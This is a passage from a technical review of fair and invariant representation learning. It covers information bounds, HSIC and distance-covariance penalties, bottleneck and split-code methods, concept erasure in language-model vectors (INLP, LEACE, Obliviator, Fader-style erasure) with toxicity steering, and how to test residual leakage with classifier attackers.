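| Code records the smile | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
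| Code records the smile and the glasses | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Code is the same for every face | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Code records the smile, but the decoder ignores S | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, the bound is too high because the decoder is poor. A poor decoder makes a clean code look as if it leaks, and training may then discard more of the content than necessary. An adversary instead gives a lower bound on I(Z;S), so a poor one fails to detect leakage.

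The bound has a second source of slack. Computing I(Z;X) requires the distribution of codes over all photographs, which is a mixture of one normal distribution per photograph. Moyer and colleagues replaced I(Z;X) with the average KL divergence between the code distributions of pairs of photographs, which has a simple formula but can be much larger. Suppose there are only two photographs, equally common, whose codes have a standard deviation of 1 and means 10 apart. The code reveals which photograph it came from, so I(Z;X) is about ln 2 = 0.69 nats. The KL divergence between the two distributions is 50 nats, so the average over all pairs, including each photograph with itself, is 25 nats.

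The bound does not give a developer a usable guarantee either, because H(X|S) is unknown for real photographs. Training can lower the bound without anyone knowing its value.

Moyer and colleagues therefore tested the codes with attackers. On census data with gender as S, an attacker predicted gender from their codes with 77.6% accuracy, compared with 88.2% for the variational fair autoencoder and 88.8% for the adversarial method of Xie and colleagues. Always guessing the larger group gives 67.5%, so the bound removed about half of the leakage that remained with the other two methods. All three methods predicted income with between 83% and 84% accuracy. Moyer and colleagues could not reproduce the low leakage that Xie and colleagues had reported, and acknowledge that their attacker may have been stronger.

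### Kernel dependence and distance covariance

The MMD compares groups, so it does not apply directly to a continuous attribute such as the angle of the light, but the *Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion* (HSIC) does. *Kernel Dependence Regularizers and Gaussian Processes with Applications to Algorithmic Fairness* (2019) describes HSIC as an MMD between the distribution of real pairs of Z and S and the distribution of pairs formed by matching codes and attribute values at random.

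To estimate HSIC from a batch of n examples, fill one n-by-n table K with the similarities k(zᵢ, zⱼ) between codes and another, L, with the similarities l(sᵢ, sⱼ) between attribute values. The usual estimate is

HSIC = (1/n²) · tr(KHLH), where H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ.

Multiplying by H on both sides centres a table, so every row and column averages zero. The trace then multiplies the two tables entry by entry and adds up the results. HSIC is large when examples with similar attribute values tend to have similar codes.

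Lopez, Regier and colleagues (2018), in *Information Constraints on Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, used HSIC as a penalty in a variational autoencoder. They proved that the MMD penalty is a special case, in which l equals 1 for two members of the same group and 0 otherwise. For two groups, HSIC is then 2p²(1 − p)² times the MMD, where p is one group's share of the data. This factor is 0.125 for groups of equal size but 0.016 if one person in ten wears glasses. With the same penalty weight, the pressure to remove S would be about an eighth as strong in the second case.

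An HSIC of zero implies independence only for some kernels. Gaussian kernels are among them, according to *Kernel Dependence Regularizers and Gaussian Processes with Applications to Algorithmic Fairness*. With linear kernels, which multiply the two codes together, HSIC detects only linear relationships. It would be zero for the codes 0, −1 and +1 above, even though they reveal exactly who wears glasses.

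Even a Gaussian kernel can miss a dependence if its width does not suit the scale of the codes. If the encoder divides those codes by ten, the MMD falls from 0.77 to 0.0003 at the same γ, and HSIC falls by the same factor. An attacker can multiply the codes by ten and predict glasses as well as before. An encoder can therefore lower a fixed-kernel penalty by shrinking the codes instead of removing S. In the variational fair autoencoder, the KL term counters this by pulling the codes towards a standard normal distribution.

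Researchers often set the kernel's width to the median distance between data points, which adapts it to the data's scale. *Kernel Tuning for the HSIC-Based Global Sensitivity Analysis of High-Dimensional Models* (2026), which studies how a model's inputs affect its output, found that this rule makes HSIC estimates numerically unstable in high dimensions. A width that accounts for the number of dimensions solved the problem in its tests.

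This is difficult partly because distances between random points become nearly equal as the number of dimensions grows. For codes of 512 independent standard normal numbers, the median rule gives about two thirds of all pairs a similarity between 0.59 and 0.63. Centring the table of similarities then leaves very little to measure.

The usual HSIC estimate is above zero on average even when Z and S are independent. *Learning Representations for Independence Testing* (2024) notes that this bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so it is largest in small batches. With the median rule, two equal groups and 100 examples, the bias is about 0.002, and a weak dependence in a large code may produce an HSIC of similar size. The bias also falls when all codes become more alike, so minimising the estimate slightly rewards a less informative code. An unbiased estimator avoids this, although its value still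 varies randomly from batch to batch.

*Distance covariance* needs no kernel width. It compares distances instead of similarities:

DC(Z,S) = E[‖Z − Z′‖ · ‖S − S′‖] − 2E[‖Z − Z′‖ · ‖S − S″‖] + E‖Z − Z′‖ · E‖S − S′‖,

where (Z′, S′) and (Z″, S″) are further examples drawn independently. It is zero exactly when Z and S are independent, and it works for discrete and continuous attributes. For the codes 0, −1 and +1 it equals 0.125. Dividing the codes by ten reduces it to 0.0125, so distance covariance still depends on scale, but much less than the Gaussian kernel did.

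Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Fair Learning*, trained an encoder and a label predictor together to minimise

L(Y) + λ · DC(S,Z) − μ · DC(Y,Z).

The last term rewards codes that depend on the label. For their experiments, they used a version that targets equalized odds by measuring the dependence on S separately within each label class. The method ranked first or second in 30 of 48 comparisons of accuracy and fairness on tabular, text and image data. Its fairness gains largely survived when they discarded the original predictor and trained a new one on the codes. Their theory also limits the gap between groups for new predictors, but only for those in a specified class, because a more flexible predictor could exploit a small remaining dependence.

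### Codes with little room for the attribute

The penalties so far measure the information about S in the code and reduce it. A developer can also limit how much the code can hold and give S to the decoder separately, so that storing S in the code wastes space. *AUTOVC* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) used this idea for *voice conversion*, which makes a recording of one person sound as if another person had spoken the same words.

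AutoVC's encoder receives a spectrogram, which describes the sound with 5,000 numbers per second (80 for each of 62.5 time steps), and reduces it to a code of 125 numbers per second. The decoder receives this code and a separate vector describing the speaker's voice, which a previously trained network computes from recordings of that speaker. The model is trained to rebuild the original recording, and an extra loss term penalizes differences between the original code and the code obtained by encoding the output. To convert a voice, the user replaces the speaker vector with another person's.

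If the code is too wide, the encoder can copy the whole recording into it, including the speaker's voice, while a code that is too narrow loses some of the words or intonation. At widths in between, leaving out the speaker's voice harms the reconstruction least, because the decoder already has that information.

Qian and colleagues proved that an ideal encoder and decoder approach perfect conversion as the recordings get longer, provided the code is exactly the right size. The proof assumes that every speaker's speech carries the same amount of information and that all recordings of one speaker give the same speaker vector. The proof does not give the right size for real speech, so they chose it by tuning.

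They tested three sizes by training an attacker to recognise which of 40 speakers a code came from. Random guessing is right 2.5% of the time.

| Code | Numbers per second | Reconstruction error | Attacker's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 16 | 34.6 | 7.5% |
| AutoVC | 125 | 8.59 | 12.0% |
| Wide | 4,000 | 3.85 | 70.5% |

The middle bottleneck size removed most of the speaker information but made reconstruction moderately worse. The comparison slightly overstates the effect of width, because the wide model was also trained without the extra term. On 20 speakers, an attacker identified the speaker with 14.2% accuracy from AutoVC's codes and 45.1% from those of an earlier system that used an adversary. The two systems also differed in other ways, so this result doesn't prove that a bottleneck is better than an adversary in general.

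A narrow code can still store the speaker. Identifying one of 40 people takes only 5.3 bits, which would fit easily. The method relies on the words needing all of the code's capacity, because any spare capacity can hold S. The pressure to remove an attribute is weak if it takes few bits to store.

The number of entries in a code is also a poor measure of its capacity, because a single entry with unlimited precision can store any amount of information. Quantising the code sets a firm limit. If the encoder must choose each entry from a fixed list of 512, an entry carries at most nine bits. Noise limits capacity too, because it makes nearby codes hard to tell apart. In a variational autoencoder, the average KL term is an upper bound on I(Z;S), and *Learning Controllable Fair Representations* uses this bound for fairness.

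Increasing the weight on that term makes the code noisier and removes more of S, but also more of everything else. In the digit experiments, *Invariant Representations from Adversarially Censored Autoencoders* found that both a heavier KL term and an adversary could bring the classifier's accuracy close to chance, but the heavier KL term damaged the model's fit more and produced blurrier digits. The noise must also remain in the code that people use. Louizos and colleagues predicted from randomly drawn codes instead of the means because they found that the extra noise helped invariance.

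### Splitting the code in two

A decoder needs information about S, and a label often provides too little. The label "glasses" does not describe the frames, and a list of names cannot describe a person who was not in the training data. *Disentangling factors of variation in deep representations using adversarial training* (Mathieu, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) therefore used an encoder that produced two codes, one for the person's identity and one, Z, for everything else, such as pose and lighting. Training required only labels showing which pictures had the same identity.

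Reconstruction alone would allow Z to carry the whole picture, leaving the identity code unused. Mathieu and colleagues prevented this by mixing codes from different pictures:

1. Take two pictures of person A and one of person B.
2. Rebuild the first picture of A from its own Z and the identity code of the *second* picture of A. The identity code then cannot be used to store the first picture's pose.
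3. Combine the Z of A's picture with B's identity code. No correct answer exists for this combination, so a critic judges whether the result looks like a real picture of B.

If Z still described A's face and the decoder used that information, the critic could detect it. The method therefore still uses an adversary, but applies it to pictures instead of codes. On photographs of 28 people, an attacker given Z misidentified the person 96.4% of the time, the same error rate as random guessing. Given the identity code instead, the attacker was wrong only 0.08% of the time.

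Jaiswal, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Adversarial Invariance*, used a split code to remove nuisance variables without labels for S. A predictor estimates Y from the first part, Z₁. The decoder rebuilds X from the second part, Z₂, and a copy of Z₁ with some entries randomly set to zero. Reconstruction is therefore more accurate when the encoder puts the details of the picture in Z₂, while training the predictor keeps the information needed for Y in Z₁. Two adversaries learn to predict each part from the other, and the encoder learns to make them fail so that the parts hold different information.

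On the photographs with five lighting directions, Z₁ gave 95% accuracy for identity and 24% for lighting, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Z₂ gave 89% accuracy for lighting. These results were better than those of the methods that used lighting labels.

This method removes what is irrelevant to Y, which is not always the same as removing S. If gender helps to predict income in the training data, training favors keeping gender in Z₁. Jaiswal and colleagues warn that the method is not designed for fairness. Their follow-up, *Unified Adversarial Invariance* (Jaiswal, Wu and colleagues, 2019), adds labels for variables such as gender and a penalty to force these variables out of Z₁.

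It would be even more convenient to learn a code from photographs alone, with one number for glasses, one for the smile and so on, and then delete the number for glasses. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this is impossible without assumptions about the models and the data. Suppose two independent factors A and B, say the thickness of the frames and the width of the smile, each follow a standard normal distribution. Then

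(A + B)/√2 and (A − B)/√2

are also independent and standard normal. A decoder that uses the mixed factors can generate exactly the same photographs, equally often, as one that uses A and B. The photographs therefore contain no evidence about which pair is the right one, and deleting one of the mixed numbers would remove half of each factor. Locatello and colleagues showed that infinitely many such mixtures exist for any set of independent continuous factors, not only normal ones.

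Real data might still favour the right factors, so they also trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven sets of images. The choice of method explained 37% of the variation in how well the factors were separated, and method and penalty strength together explained 59%. The rest came from the random starting point of training. They found no reliable way to recognise the good models without labels.

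The results for split codes are consistent with this. Jaiswal and colleagues had labels for Y, which determine what belongs in Z₁, and Mathieu and colleagues knew which pictures showed the same person. Neither method tries to separate the remaining factors from one another.

Locatello and colleagues also found that stronger penalties generally made the randomly drawn numbers in a noisy code less dependent on one another, but made their means more dependent. Researchers usually use the means as the representation, so a property that training enforces on the noisy code may not hold for the means.

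A recent split-code method uses labels for both S and Y. Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues (2026), in *FairSplit*, assign each number in the code either to a fair part, which the classifier uses, or to a sensitive part, which it never sees. For each number, they compute its variation within the label classes, V(Y), and within the groups defined by S, V(S). The number goes to the fair part if

V(S) / (V(Y) + V(S)) > ½.

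For example, a number that is nearly the same for all smiling people but varies widely among women and among men belongs in the fair part. Training also lowers the HSIC between the fair part and S and raises the HSIC between the sensitive part and S. The balance between fairness and accuracy stayed stable over a range of kernel widths.

Shkabrii and colleagues proved that the largest difference between the groups' average classifier outputs is at most

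c · B · √(Kd) · √HSIC,

where d is the size of the fair part, K the number of label classes, B the classifier's largest weight and c a constant that depends on the group sizes. A smaller fair part and a lower HSIC thus both tighten the limit. It applies to attributes with any number of groups, but it can be loose when one group is small. If the smallest group makes up a tenth of the data, c can be as large as 14.

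The theorem covers only linear classifiers and uses HSIC with linear kernels, but training uses a Gaussian kernel. A linear classifier's average output depends only on the average code, so equal averages are enough to make the limit zero. Someone who trains a nonlinear classifier on the fair part could still find differences between the groups that the theorem does not cover.

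## Erasing an attribute from the representations of a trained language model

A developer who wants to remove gender from a large language model's representations can rarely retrain the model, because training is expensive and other systems may depend on the current version. Concept erasure instead starts from vectors that the model has already computed, each labeled with its value of S. The developer uses these to fit a function that changes each vector, then applies the function to every new vector before anyone else uses that vector. Let X now be the language model's vector and Z the vector after erasure. Most of these methods do not need labels for Y, because the developer may not know what the vectors will be used for.

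### Linear erasure: INLP and LEACE

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). It begins by training a linear classifier, which predicts S from a score w·X + b. It then removes from every vector the part that lies along w:

Z = X − w(w·X)/(w·w).

The classifier now gives every vector the same score, so it can no longer predict S. A new classifier may still predict S from another direction, so INLP repeats both steps until no linear classifier does better than always choosing the most common value. With a binary attribute, each round removes one dimension.

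Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on GloVe, which represents each word as a vector. They used 7,500 male-associated words, 7,500 female-associated words and 7,500 neutral words. Before INLP, a linear classifier distinguished male-associated from female-associated words with 100% accuracy. After 35 rounds, its accuracy was 49.3%, but a neural network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%.

INLP can also remove far more than S. Suppose N is content unrelated to gender, and X has two numbers. The first is N + 1 for women and N − 1 for men, and the second is N. The first minus the second is 1 for women and −1 for men, so the first classifier uses w = (1, −1). Removing that direction leaves only the sum, 2N ± 1, which still predicts gender 69% of the time if N is standard normal. The next round removes the sum too, which leaves nothing of X.

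LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, avoids this with a single formula. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, derived it for attributes with any number of values. For a binary attribute it simplifies to

Z = X − d · [dᵀΣ⁻¹(X − μ)] / [dᵀΣ⁻¹d],

where d is the difference between the two groups' mean vectors, μ is the overall mean and Σ is the covariance matrix of X. The first bracket is a score, and up to scale it is the best linear prediction of S in the least-squares sense. LEACE moves each vector along d by an amount proportional to its score, which makes the two group means equal.

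In the example, d is (2, 0) and the score is proportional to the difference between the two numbers, so LEACE turns every vector into (N, N), which removes gender and keeps the content in both numbers. Projecting out d itself is simpler, but it gives (0, N) and changes the vectors twice as much in mean squared distance. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, had tested this projection on word vectors. It hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the similarities between words less. Belrose and colleagues proved that no linear function with a constant term can equalise the group means with a smaller change than LEACE makes.

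To erase 18 part-of-speech labels (noun, verb and so on) from BERT, an early language model, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while INLP removed 360 and still left some linear information about the labels.

Because LEACE changes representations so little, Belrose and colleagues could apply it at every layer of a language model to measure how much the model relies on a concept. Erasing part-of-speech information raised the prediction loss of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions had no effect. An earlier linear method, which does not adjust for correlations between the numbers in a vector, raised the loss to 3.24 and would have exaggerated the model's reliance on parts of speech.

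### What LEACE guarantees

After LEACE, the mean of Z is the same for every value of S. Belrose and colleagues proved that the means are equal exactly when, for every loss that is convex in the predictor's score, such as cross-entropy, no linear predictor of S has a lower average loss than a constant guess. The first condition implies the second because, when the loss is convex, a linear predictor's average loss over a group is at least its loss at the group's mean. If all groups have the same mean, the predictor gives the same output at each of these means, so it cannot beat a constant guess.

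This guarantee is exact only for the vectors used to compute the means and covariances. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that it does not automatically carry over to new data. A developer therefore learns nothing about leakage when a linear classifier trained on the same vectors fails.

Nonlinear classifiers are a bigger problem because they can recover S even when linear ones cannot. Suppose Z takes the four values (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1) equally often, and S = 1 when the product of the two coordinates is positive. Both groups have mean (0, 0), so LEACE would leave these vectors unchanged. A logistic regression can do no better than output one half for every point, but the sign of the product gives S exactly.

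Even for linear classifiers, the guarantee covers the loss, not the accuracy. The rule "guess S = 1 if the two numbers add up to more than 1" is linear and is right for three of the four points, while a linear rule whose boundary passes through the origin is right for exactly two. This does not contradict the theorem, because the error rate is not a convex loss. LEACE also does not guarantee fair decisions. If the same rule were used for hiring, it would accept half of the group with S = 1 and nobody from the other group. This can happen because LEACE equalises the groups' average scores, but not the share of each group that scores above a threshold.

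The predictions of a classifier trained for another purpose can also reveal the erased attribute S. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, used four clusters arranged like these points. A linear classifier with four classes can learn which quadrant a vector lies in, and the quadrant determines S. They proved that the predictions of a two-class classifier cannot reveal S, but the proof assumes that linear yes-or-no decisions cannot predict S. The rule with 75% accuracy shows that LEACE does not ensure this.

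The attribute can also stay linearly readable among people with the same label. In the four-point example, let Y = 1 when the first number is positive. Among examples with Y = 1, the sign of the second number gives S. After applying LEACE, He, Li and colleagues found this kind of leakage in the codes of all four image models they tested on celebrity photographs. Their variant of LEACE equalises the means separately within each label class, which requires labels for Y. INLP has a similar option, which trains each round's classifier on the members of a single profession.

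Belrose and colleagues tested erasure on Bias in Bios, a collection of short biographies labelled with gender and one of 28 professions. When they erased gender from BERT's vectors for these texts, a classifier's accuracy at predicting professions fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap across professions between its recognition rates for women and men fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they refitted the classifier to the erased vectors, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap went back up to 0.158.

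Belrose and colleagues suspected that no practical method could protect S from every nonlinear attacker without destroying other content, unless the developer knows in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, the vector could store S in encrypted form. Later work has still tried to approximate this protection.

### Obliviator's two alternating steps

*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) uses HSIC, the kernel measure of dependence described earlier, to detect nonlinear traces of S. Its method, Obliviator, processes the vectors in rounds of two steps each.

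1. A small neural network is the encoder for the round. It turns the round's input X′ into a code Z, and training minimises

HSIC(Z,S) − τ₁ HSIC(Z,X) − τ₂ HSIC(Z,X′) − τ₃ HSIC(Z,Y).

The first term removes S. The other terms encourage the encoder to keep Z dependent on the original vector, the round's input and the task label Y. If there are no labels for Y, the last term is omitted.

2. Obliviator then computes new features from Z. It searches a large family of smooth functions for those that have zero covariance with S and covary most strongly with X, X′ and, if available, Y. This is an eigenvalue problem, so standard software can solve it directly. The values of the best functions become the input to the next round.

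By itself, the second step is linear erasure on a richer set of features. For a binary attribute, every function it keeps has the same mean in both groups, but a combination of functions could still reveal S, as the product does in the four-point example. The next round's encoder has to remove any remaining information about S, which the second step makes easier by bringing out content that has no covariance with S.

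Akbari and colleagues tested whether the rounds were necessary by training a single encoder with the same loss. With either one or four hidden layers, the encoder's erasure levelled off and then oscillated before gender accuracy reached chance. The last traces of S are the slowest to remove. On BERT's vectors for Bias in Bios, erasure without profession labels took 483 seconds, including 324 to reduce gender accuracy from 60% to chance.

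### How far earlier methods fell short

Akbari and colleagues compared Obliviator with five earlier methods on Bias in Bios and two sets of tweets known as DIAL. In one set of tweets, Y is whether the tweet is happy or sad, and in the other it is whether the tweet mentions another user. In both sets, S is recorded as race, but the labels come from dialect, not from the writers' own reports.

They trained ten attackers on each erased code and reported the highest accuracy. Three were neural networks with two hidden layers, each from a different random start, and seven were support vector machines with a Gaussian kernel, each with different settings. Full erasure would reduce the highest accuracy to that of always guessing the more common value of S. The table shows by how many percentage points the best earlier method missed that level.

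| BERT vectors | Bias in Bios | DIAL, sentiment | DIAL, mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model fine-tuned on the task, erasure with Y labels | 14 | 13 | 12 |
| Model unchanged, erasure without Y labels | 8 | 9 | 12 |

Obliviator reached or came close to chance in every case and kept more task accuracy than the other methods at each level of leakage.

How much gender information seemed to remain depended on the attacker. For the single encoder with four hidden layers, neural network attackers predicted gender no better than chance, while a support vector machine was about 80% accurate. When Akbari and colleagues first compressed the codes with Obliviator's second step, the neural networks did about as well as the support vector machine, so the uncompressed codes had contained gender information that the networks failed to learn.

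### The language model and the sample

Erasure reduces task accuracy less in some language models than in others. On Bias in Bios, GPT-2 and BERT gave similar results, while LLaMA and DeepSeek, which are larger and newer, kept more profession accuracy at the same level of gender leakage. When erasure used profession labels, removing gender from DeepSeek's vectors reduced profession accuracy only slightly.

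Akbari and colleagues conclude that more capable models separate gender from profession better, and that the loss caused by erasure partly reflects what a particular model has learned rather than a fixed link between the two in the world. This is plausible, but the models also differ in vector length, with 768 numbers for BERT and GPT-2, 2,048 for LLaMA and 4,096 for DeepSeek. Longer vectors may simply have more room to encode the two separately.

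The sample used for erasure can matter more than the model. Akbari and colleagues took vectors from DeepMoji, a network trained on emoji use, and varied how strongly dialect correlated with sentiment. In the most skewed sample, 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African-American English. The table gives the accuracy of predicting sentiment.

| Share of African-American English among happy tweets | Before erasure | After erasure to 55% race accuracy |
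|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4% | 74.5% |
| 60% | 75.6% | 69.6% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 62.8% |
| 80% | 72.4% | 57.8% |

Erasure lowered sentiment accuracy by about one percentage point with a balanced sample and by almost 15 with the most skewed sample, which left it not far above chance. Akbari and colleagues attribute this to a biased estimate of HSIC. A more basic reason is that in the most skewed sample a tweet's sentiment predicts its dialect with 80% accuracy, so removing the dialect also removes much of the sentiment. A developer who collects an unrepresentative sample may therefore erase content that is only weakly related to S in the population.

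### A Fader Network for language-model vectors

Obliviator also uses HSIC to measure how much content it keeps, but rescaling a code changes its HSIC with X without changing the information in it. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) therefore uses HSIC only to remove S and uses reconstruction to preserve the other content.

Their design is that of a Fader Network, applied to vectors instead of photographs and with HSIC in place of the adversary. The encoder E, whose code Z has 512 numbers, and the decoder D are both small networks. Together they minimise

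‖X − D(Z, S)‖² + λ · HSIC(Z, S),

averaged over the data. Training needs no labels for Y and, without an adversary, no alternating updates. To stop the encoder from lowering HSIC by shrinking the code, Simai and colleagues rescale every code to the same length before computing it. They also use batches of 16,384 examples, which makes the estimate of HSIC more reliable.

### Why reconstruction and independence are enough

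Simai and colleagues proved that if Z is independent of S and the decoder rebuilds X perfectly from Z and S, then no code independent of S contains more information about X than Z does. The proof is simplest when X can take only a limited number of values.

1. The encoder adds no randomness, so X determines Z, and the information that Z carries about X is all the information in Z: I(X;Z) = H(Z).
2. Z is independent of S, so knowing S does not reduce the uncertainty about Z: H(Z) = H(Z|S).
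3. Once S is known, X and Z determine each other, since the encoder computes Z from X and the decoder recovers X from Z and S. Therefore H(Z|S) = H(X|S).

Together these give I(X;Z) = H(X|S). The first two steps hold for any other code independent of S that the encoder could compute from X. But such a code might merge different vectors, so its information about X is at most H(X|S). If X also determines S, then H(X) = H(S) + H(X|S), and Z has lost exactly the H(S) bits that describe the attribute.

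The proof that the code keeps "everything except S" assumes that whoever reads the code also knows S. The earlier one-bit code for glasses and smiles satisfies both conditions of the theorem, but a classifier that receives only the code cannot predict smiling at all. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that a downstream task can be done from the code alone.

### Is the remaining content independent of the attribute?

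The theorem also does not show that the two conditions can be met. Simai and colleagues assume that each vector is a function of S and some remaining content U, that different combinations of U and S give different vectors, and that U is independent of S. Then H(X|S) = H(U), so an ideal code loses none of U.

Real text violates the last assumption. Suppose 10% of women's biographies but only 1% of men's describe nurses. If Z is independent of gender and reconstruction is perfect, then by the earlier argument about glasses and age, at least 9% of the codes must stand for a nurse when S is "woman" and for another profession when S is "man". A classifier given only Z cannot determine the profession from those codes. This is one of the limits that base rates place on any independent code.

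Simai and colleagues studied the effect of such violations on artificial data. The content U consisted of three normally distributed numbers, and S took one of four values that depended on the first number with a strength from 0 (independent) to 1 (fully determined). An attacker's accuracy at predicting S from the code stayed at chance, 25%, at every strength. The second and third numbers remained almost perfectly recoverable from the code. The first became gradually harder to recover as the strength increased, but the code still retained most of it at 0.5.

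Moderate dependence thus caused a moderate loss, and only in the content tied to S. This is encouraging, but only one of the test's three content variables depended on S. In a biography, gender may be tied to profession, hobbies, family and writing style all at once, and nobody knows how strong the combined dependence is.

### Results against Obliviator

Before erasure, professions in Bias in Bios could be predicted from BERT's vectors with 80.5% accuracy. After erasing gender, Simai and colleagues predicted professions with about 74% accuracy when an attacker's accuracy on gender was about 56%. Always guessing "male" is right 53.7% of the time. At the same level of gender leakage, Obliviator's profession accuracy was 56% without profession labels and 61% with them. The table gives approximate results for all four language models.

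| Language model | Attacker's accuracy on gender | Profession accuracy, Simai and colleagues | Profession accuracy, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek | 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| LLaMA | 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

The advantage was smaller on tweets. For mentions, the new method matched Obliviator with task labels, and for sentiment it did better at low leakage.

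Simai and colleagues ran this comparison themselves. They trained each method with five random seeds and reported the run with the best balance of task accuracy and leakage, whereas Akbari and colleagues had reported their lowest curve. The two groups' results for DeepSeek are also hard to reconcile. Akbari and colleagues described the loss of accuracy with profession labels as mild, but in this comparison Obliviator reached at most 70%, about 15 points below the accuracy on the original vectors. The choice of seed alone is unlikely to explain the 18-point gap on BERT, but an independent comparison would help settle how large the advantage is.

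The main attacker was a neural network with five hidden layers. Simai and colleagues trained it from three random starts and counted the highest accuracy. They also tried a network with four hidden layers, a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which guesses S from the most similar codes. On Bias in Bios, these three predicted gender with 54.3% to 56.8% accuracy. On the tweets labelled for mentions, where chance is 50.1%, the network reached 52.9% and the nearest-neighbour classifier 57.3%, so an audit that used only the network would have missed most of the leakage.

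A statistical test confirmed that the codes for tweets were not fully independent of S. Simai and colleagues computed HSIC on new data and compared it with the values after shuffling the labels. The test never detected dependence in samples of 1,000 tweets. With 5,000 tweets, it detected dependence in 13 of 20 samples for mentions and 10 of 20 for sentiment, compared with about one in 20 expected by chance. It detected dependence in every sample of the original BERT vectors, even with 1,000 tweets. The method therefore removed most of the dependence, but the trained codes do not meet the theorem's condition, and someone with enough labelled examples may be able to exploit what is left.

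### Steering with the same decoder

The decoder can also change the attribute, as in a Fader Network. If it receives the code of a woman's biography with S set to "man", it should produce a vector that represents the same person, but as a man. Researchers call such changes to a language model's vectors *steering*.

Simai and colleagues proved that the change is exact if the theorem's conditions hold and no rearrangement of the values of U, other than leaving them all in place, preserves their probabilities. This excludes the one-bit code above, which works only because smiling and not smiling are equally common and can therefore be swapped. Even a normal distribution fails this condition, since reflecting the values around the mean leaves their probabilities unchanged. In the artificial data U was normally distributed, yet steering still came close to the correct vectors, with a mean squared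 error of 0.011 when U and S were independent, compared with 1.53 for leaving the vectors alone. The network evidently learned a simple solution that the theory does not guarantee. The error rose to 0.206 when U fully determined S.

After BERT's vectors for women's biographies were steered, a classifier trained on the original vectors labelled 99.9% of them as male, and another classifier recognised the profession 78.2% of the time. But *mean matching*, which only adds the difference between the two groups' means, did equally well on both measures.

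The methods differ in how much of the original attribute they leave behind. Simai and colleagues steered each vector from a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to the other gender, then trained a new classifier to recover the original one. The classifier's accuracy was 63.3%, compared with 93.8% after mean matching and 78.1% with no steering. Their method also lowered profession accuracy from 56.2% to 49.5%.

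Steering while a model writes text is harder, because the decoder's small reconstruction errors build up from word to word. When Simai and colleagues replaced the internal vectors of the language model Qwen2.5-7B with decoded ones at every step, the text became unusable. They therefore kept the original vector and added only the change that the decoder makes when S switches from s to s′:

X + β · [D(Z, s′) − D(Z, s)],

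where β sets the strength. They used this to make the model's continuations of 1,000 prompts less toxic. The table compares methods at settings that kept the text about equally close to the topic of the prompt. An automatic classifier scored toxicity, and *perplexity* measures how unlikely the text is according to the unmodified model, so lower is better for both.

| Method | Toxicity | Perplexity | Similarity to the prompt |
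|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.163 | 3.44 | 0.387 |
| Mean matching | 0.095 | 3.74 | 0.358 |
| Activation addition (adds a fixed vector) | 0.076 | 4.03 | 0.335 |
| MiMiC (matches means and covariances) | 0.078 | 3.94 | 0.351 |
| Simai and colleagues | 0.074 | 3.81 | 0.352 |

The new method had the lowest toxicity by a small margin, and its text was more fluent than that of the two closest competitors. With much stronger steering, it tied with MiMiC on toxicity, at 0.018, and had a lower perplexity (6.86 compared with 7.66).

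A method can steer a model well without erasing the attribute from its vectors. Adding a change to the original vector leaves most of the original information in place. The three competing methods are also reversible, so anyone who knows the formula can undo them. After MiMiC, a new attacker could tell whether Qwen's original vector was toxic with 71.3% accuracy, but undoing the steering raised this to 84.9%, close to the 86.8% for untouched vectors. Replacing the whole vector with the decoder's output cannot be undone in this way, because the vector has passed through the smaller code. An attacker still reached 77.1% accuracy on the replaced vectors, compared with 71.4% from the prompt's topic alone.

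## Testing whether the attribute can still be recovered

How much a code seems to reveal depends on how thoroughly someone tests it. For example, a support vector machine found gender information that Akbari and colleagues' neural networks missed. A weak test makes a removal method look better than it is, and the people who run the test often built the method.

### How to run the test

The tester takes the position of someone who receives the codes and has some labelled examples.

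1. Freeze the encoder and compute the codes exactly as other people will receive them, with the same layer, noise and rounding.
2. Train new attackers of several kinds. These should include a linear classifier, a neural network at least as large as the adversary, and something that works differently, such as a support vector machine or a nearest-neighbour classifier, which found most of the leakage in one of Simai and colleagues' tests.
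3. Tune each attacker's size, learning rate and training time on validation data, then report the most successful attacker's accuracy on separate test data.
4. Use examples that the encoder did not train on, and keep all of one person's examples on the same side of the split. Otherwise an attacker can recognise a patient from an earlier hospital stay and recall the label.
5. Compare the accuracy with that of always guessing the most common value of S, or test on data where all values are equally common.
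6. Give a confidence interval. With 10,000 independent test examples and a balanced binary attribute, chance alone moves the accuracy by about one percentage point in either direction. With 500 examples, it moves it by more than four.

A test set that balances S within each label class measures only what the code reveals about S beyond Y. If men wrote 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones, an attacker could predict gender fairly well just by recognising the mood. Balancing removes this shortcut, but a real recipient can use it, so a developer who promises full independence also needs to test on data with the natural proportions.

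### An adversary at chance and an attacker above it

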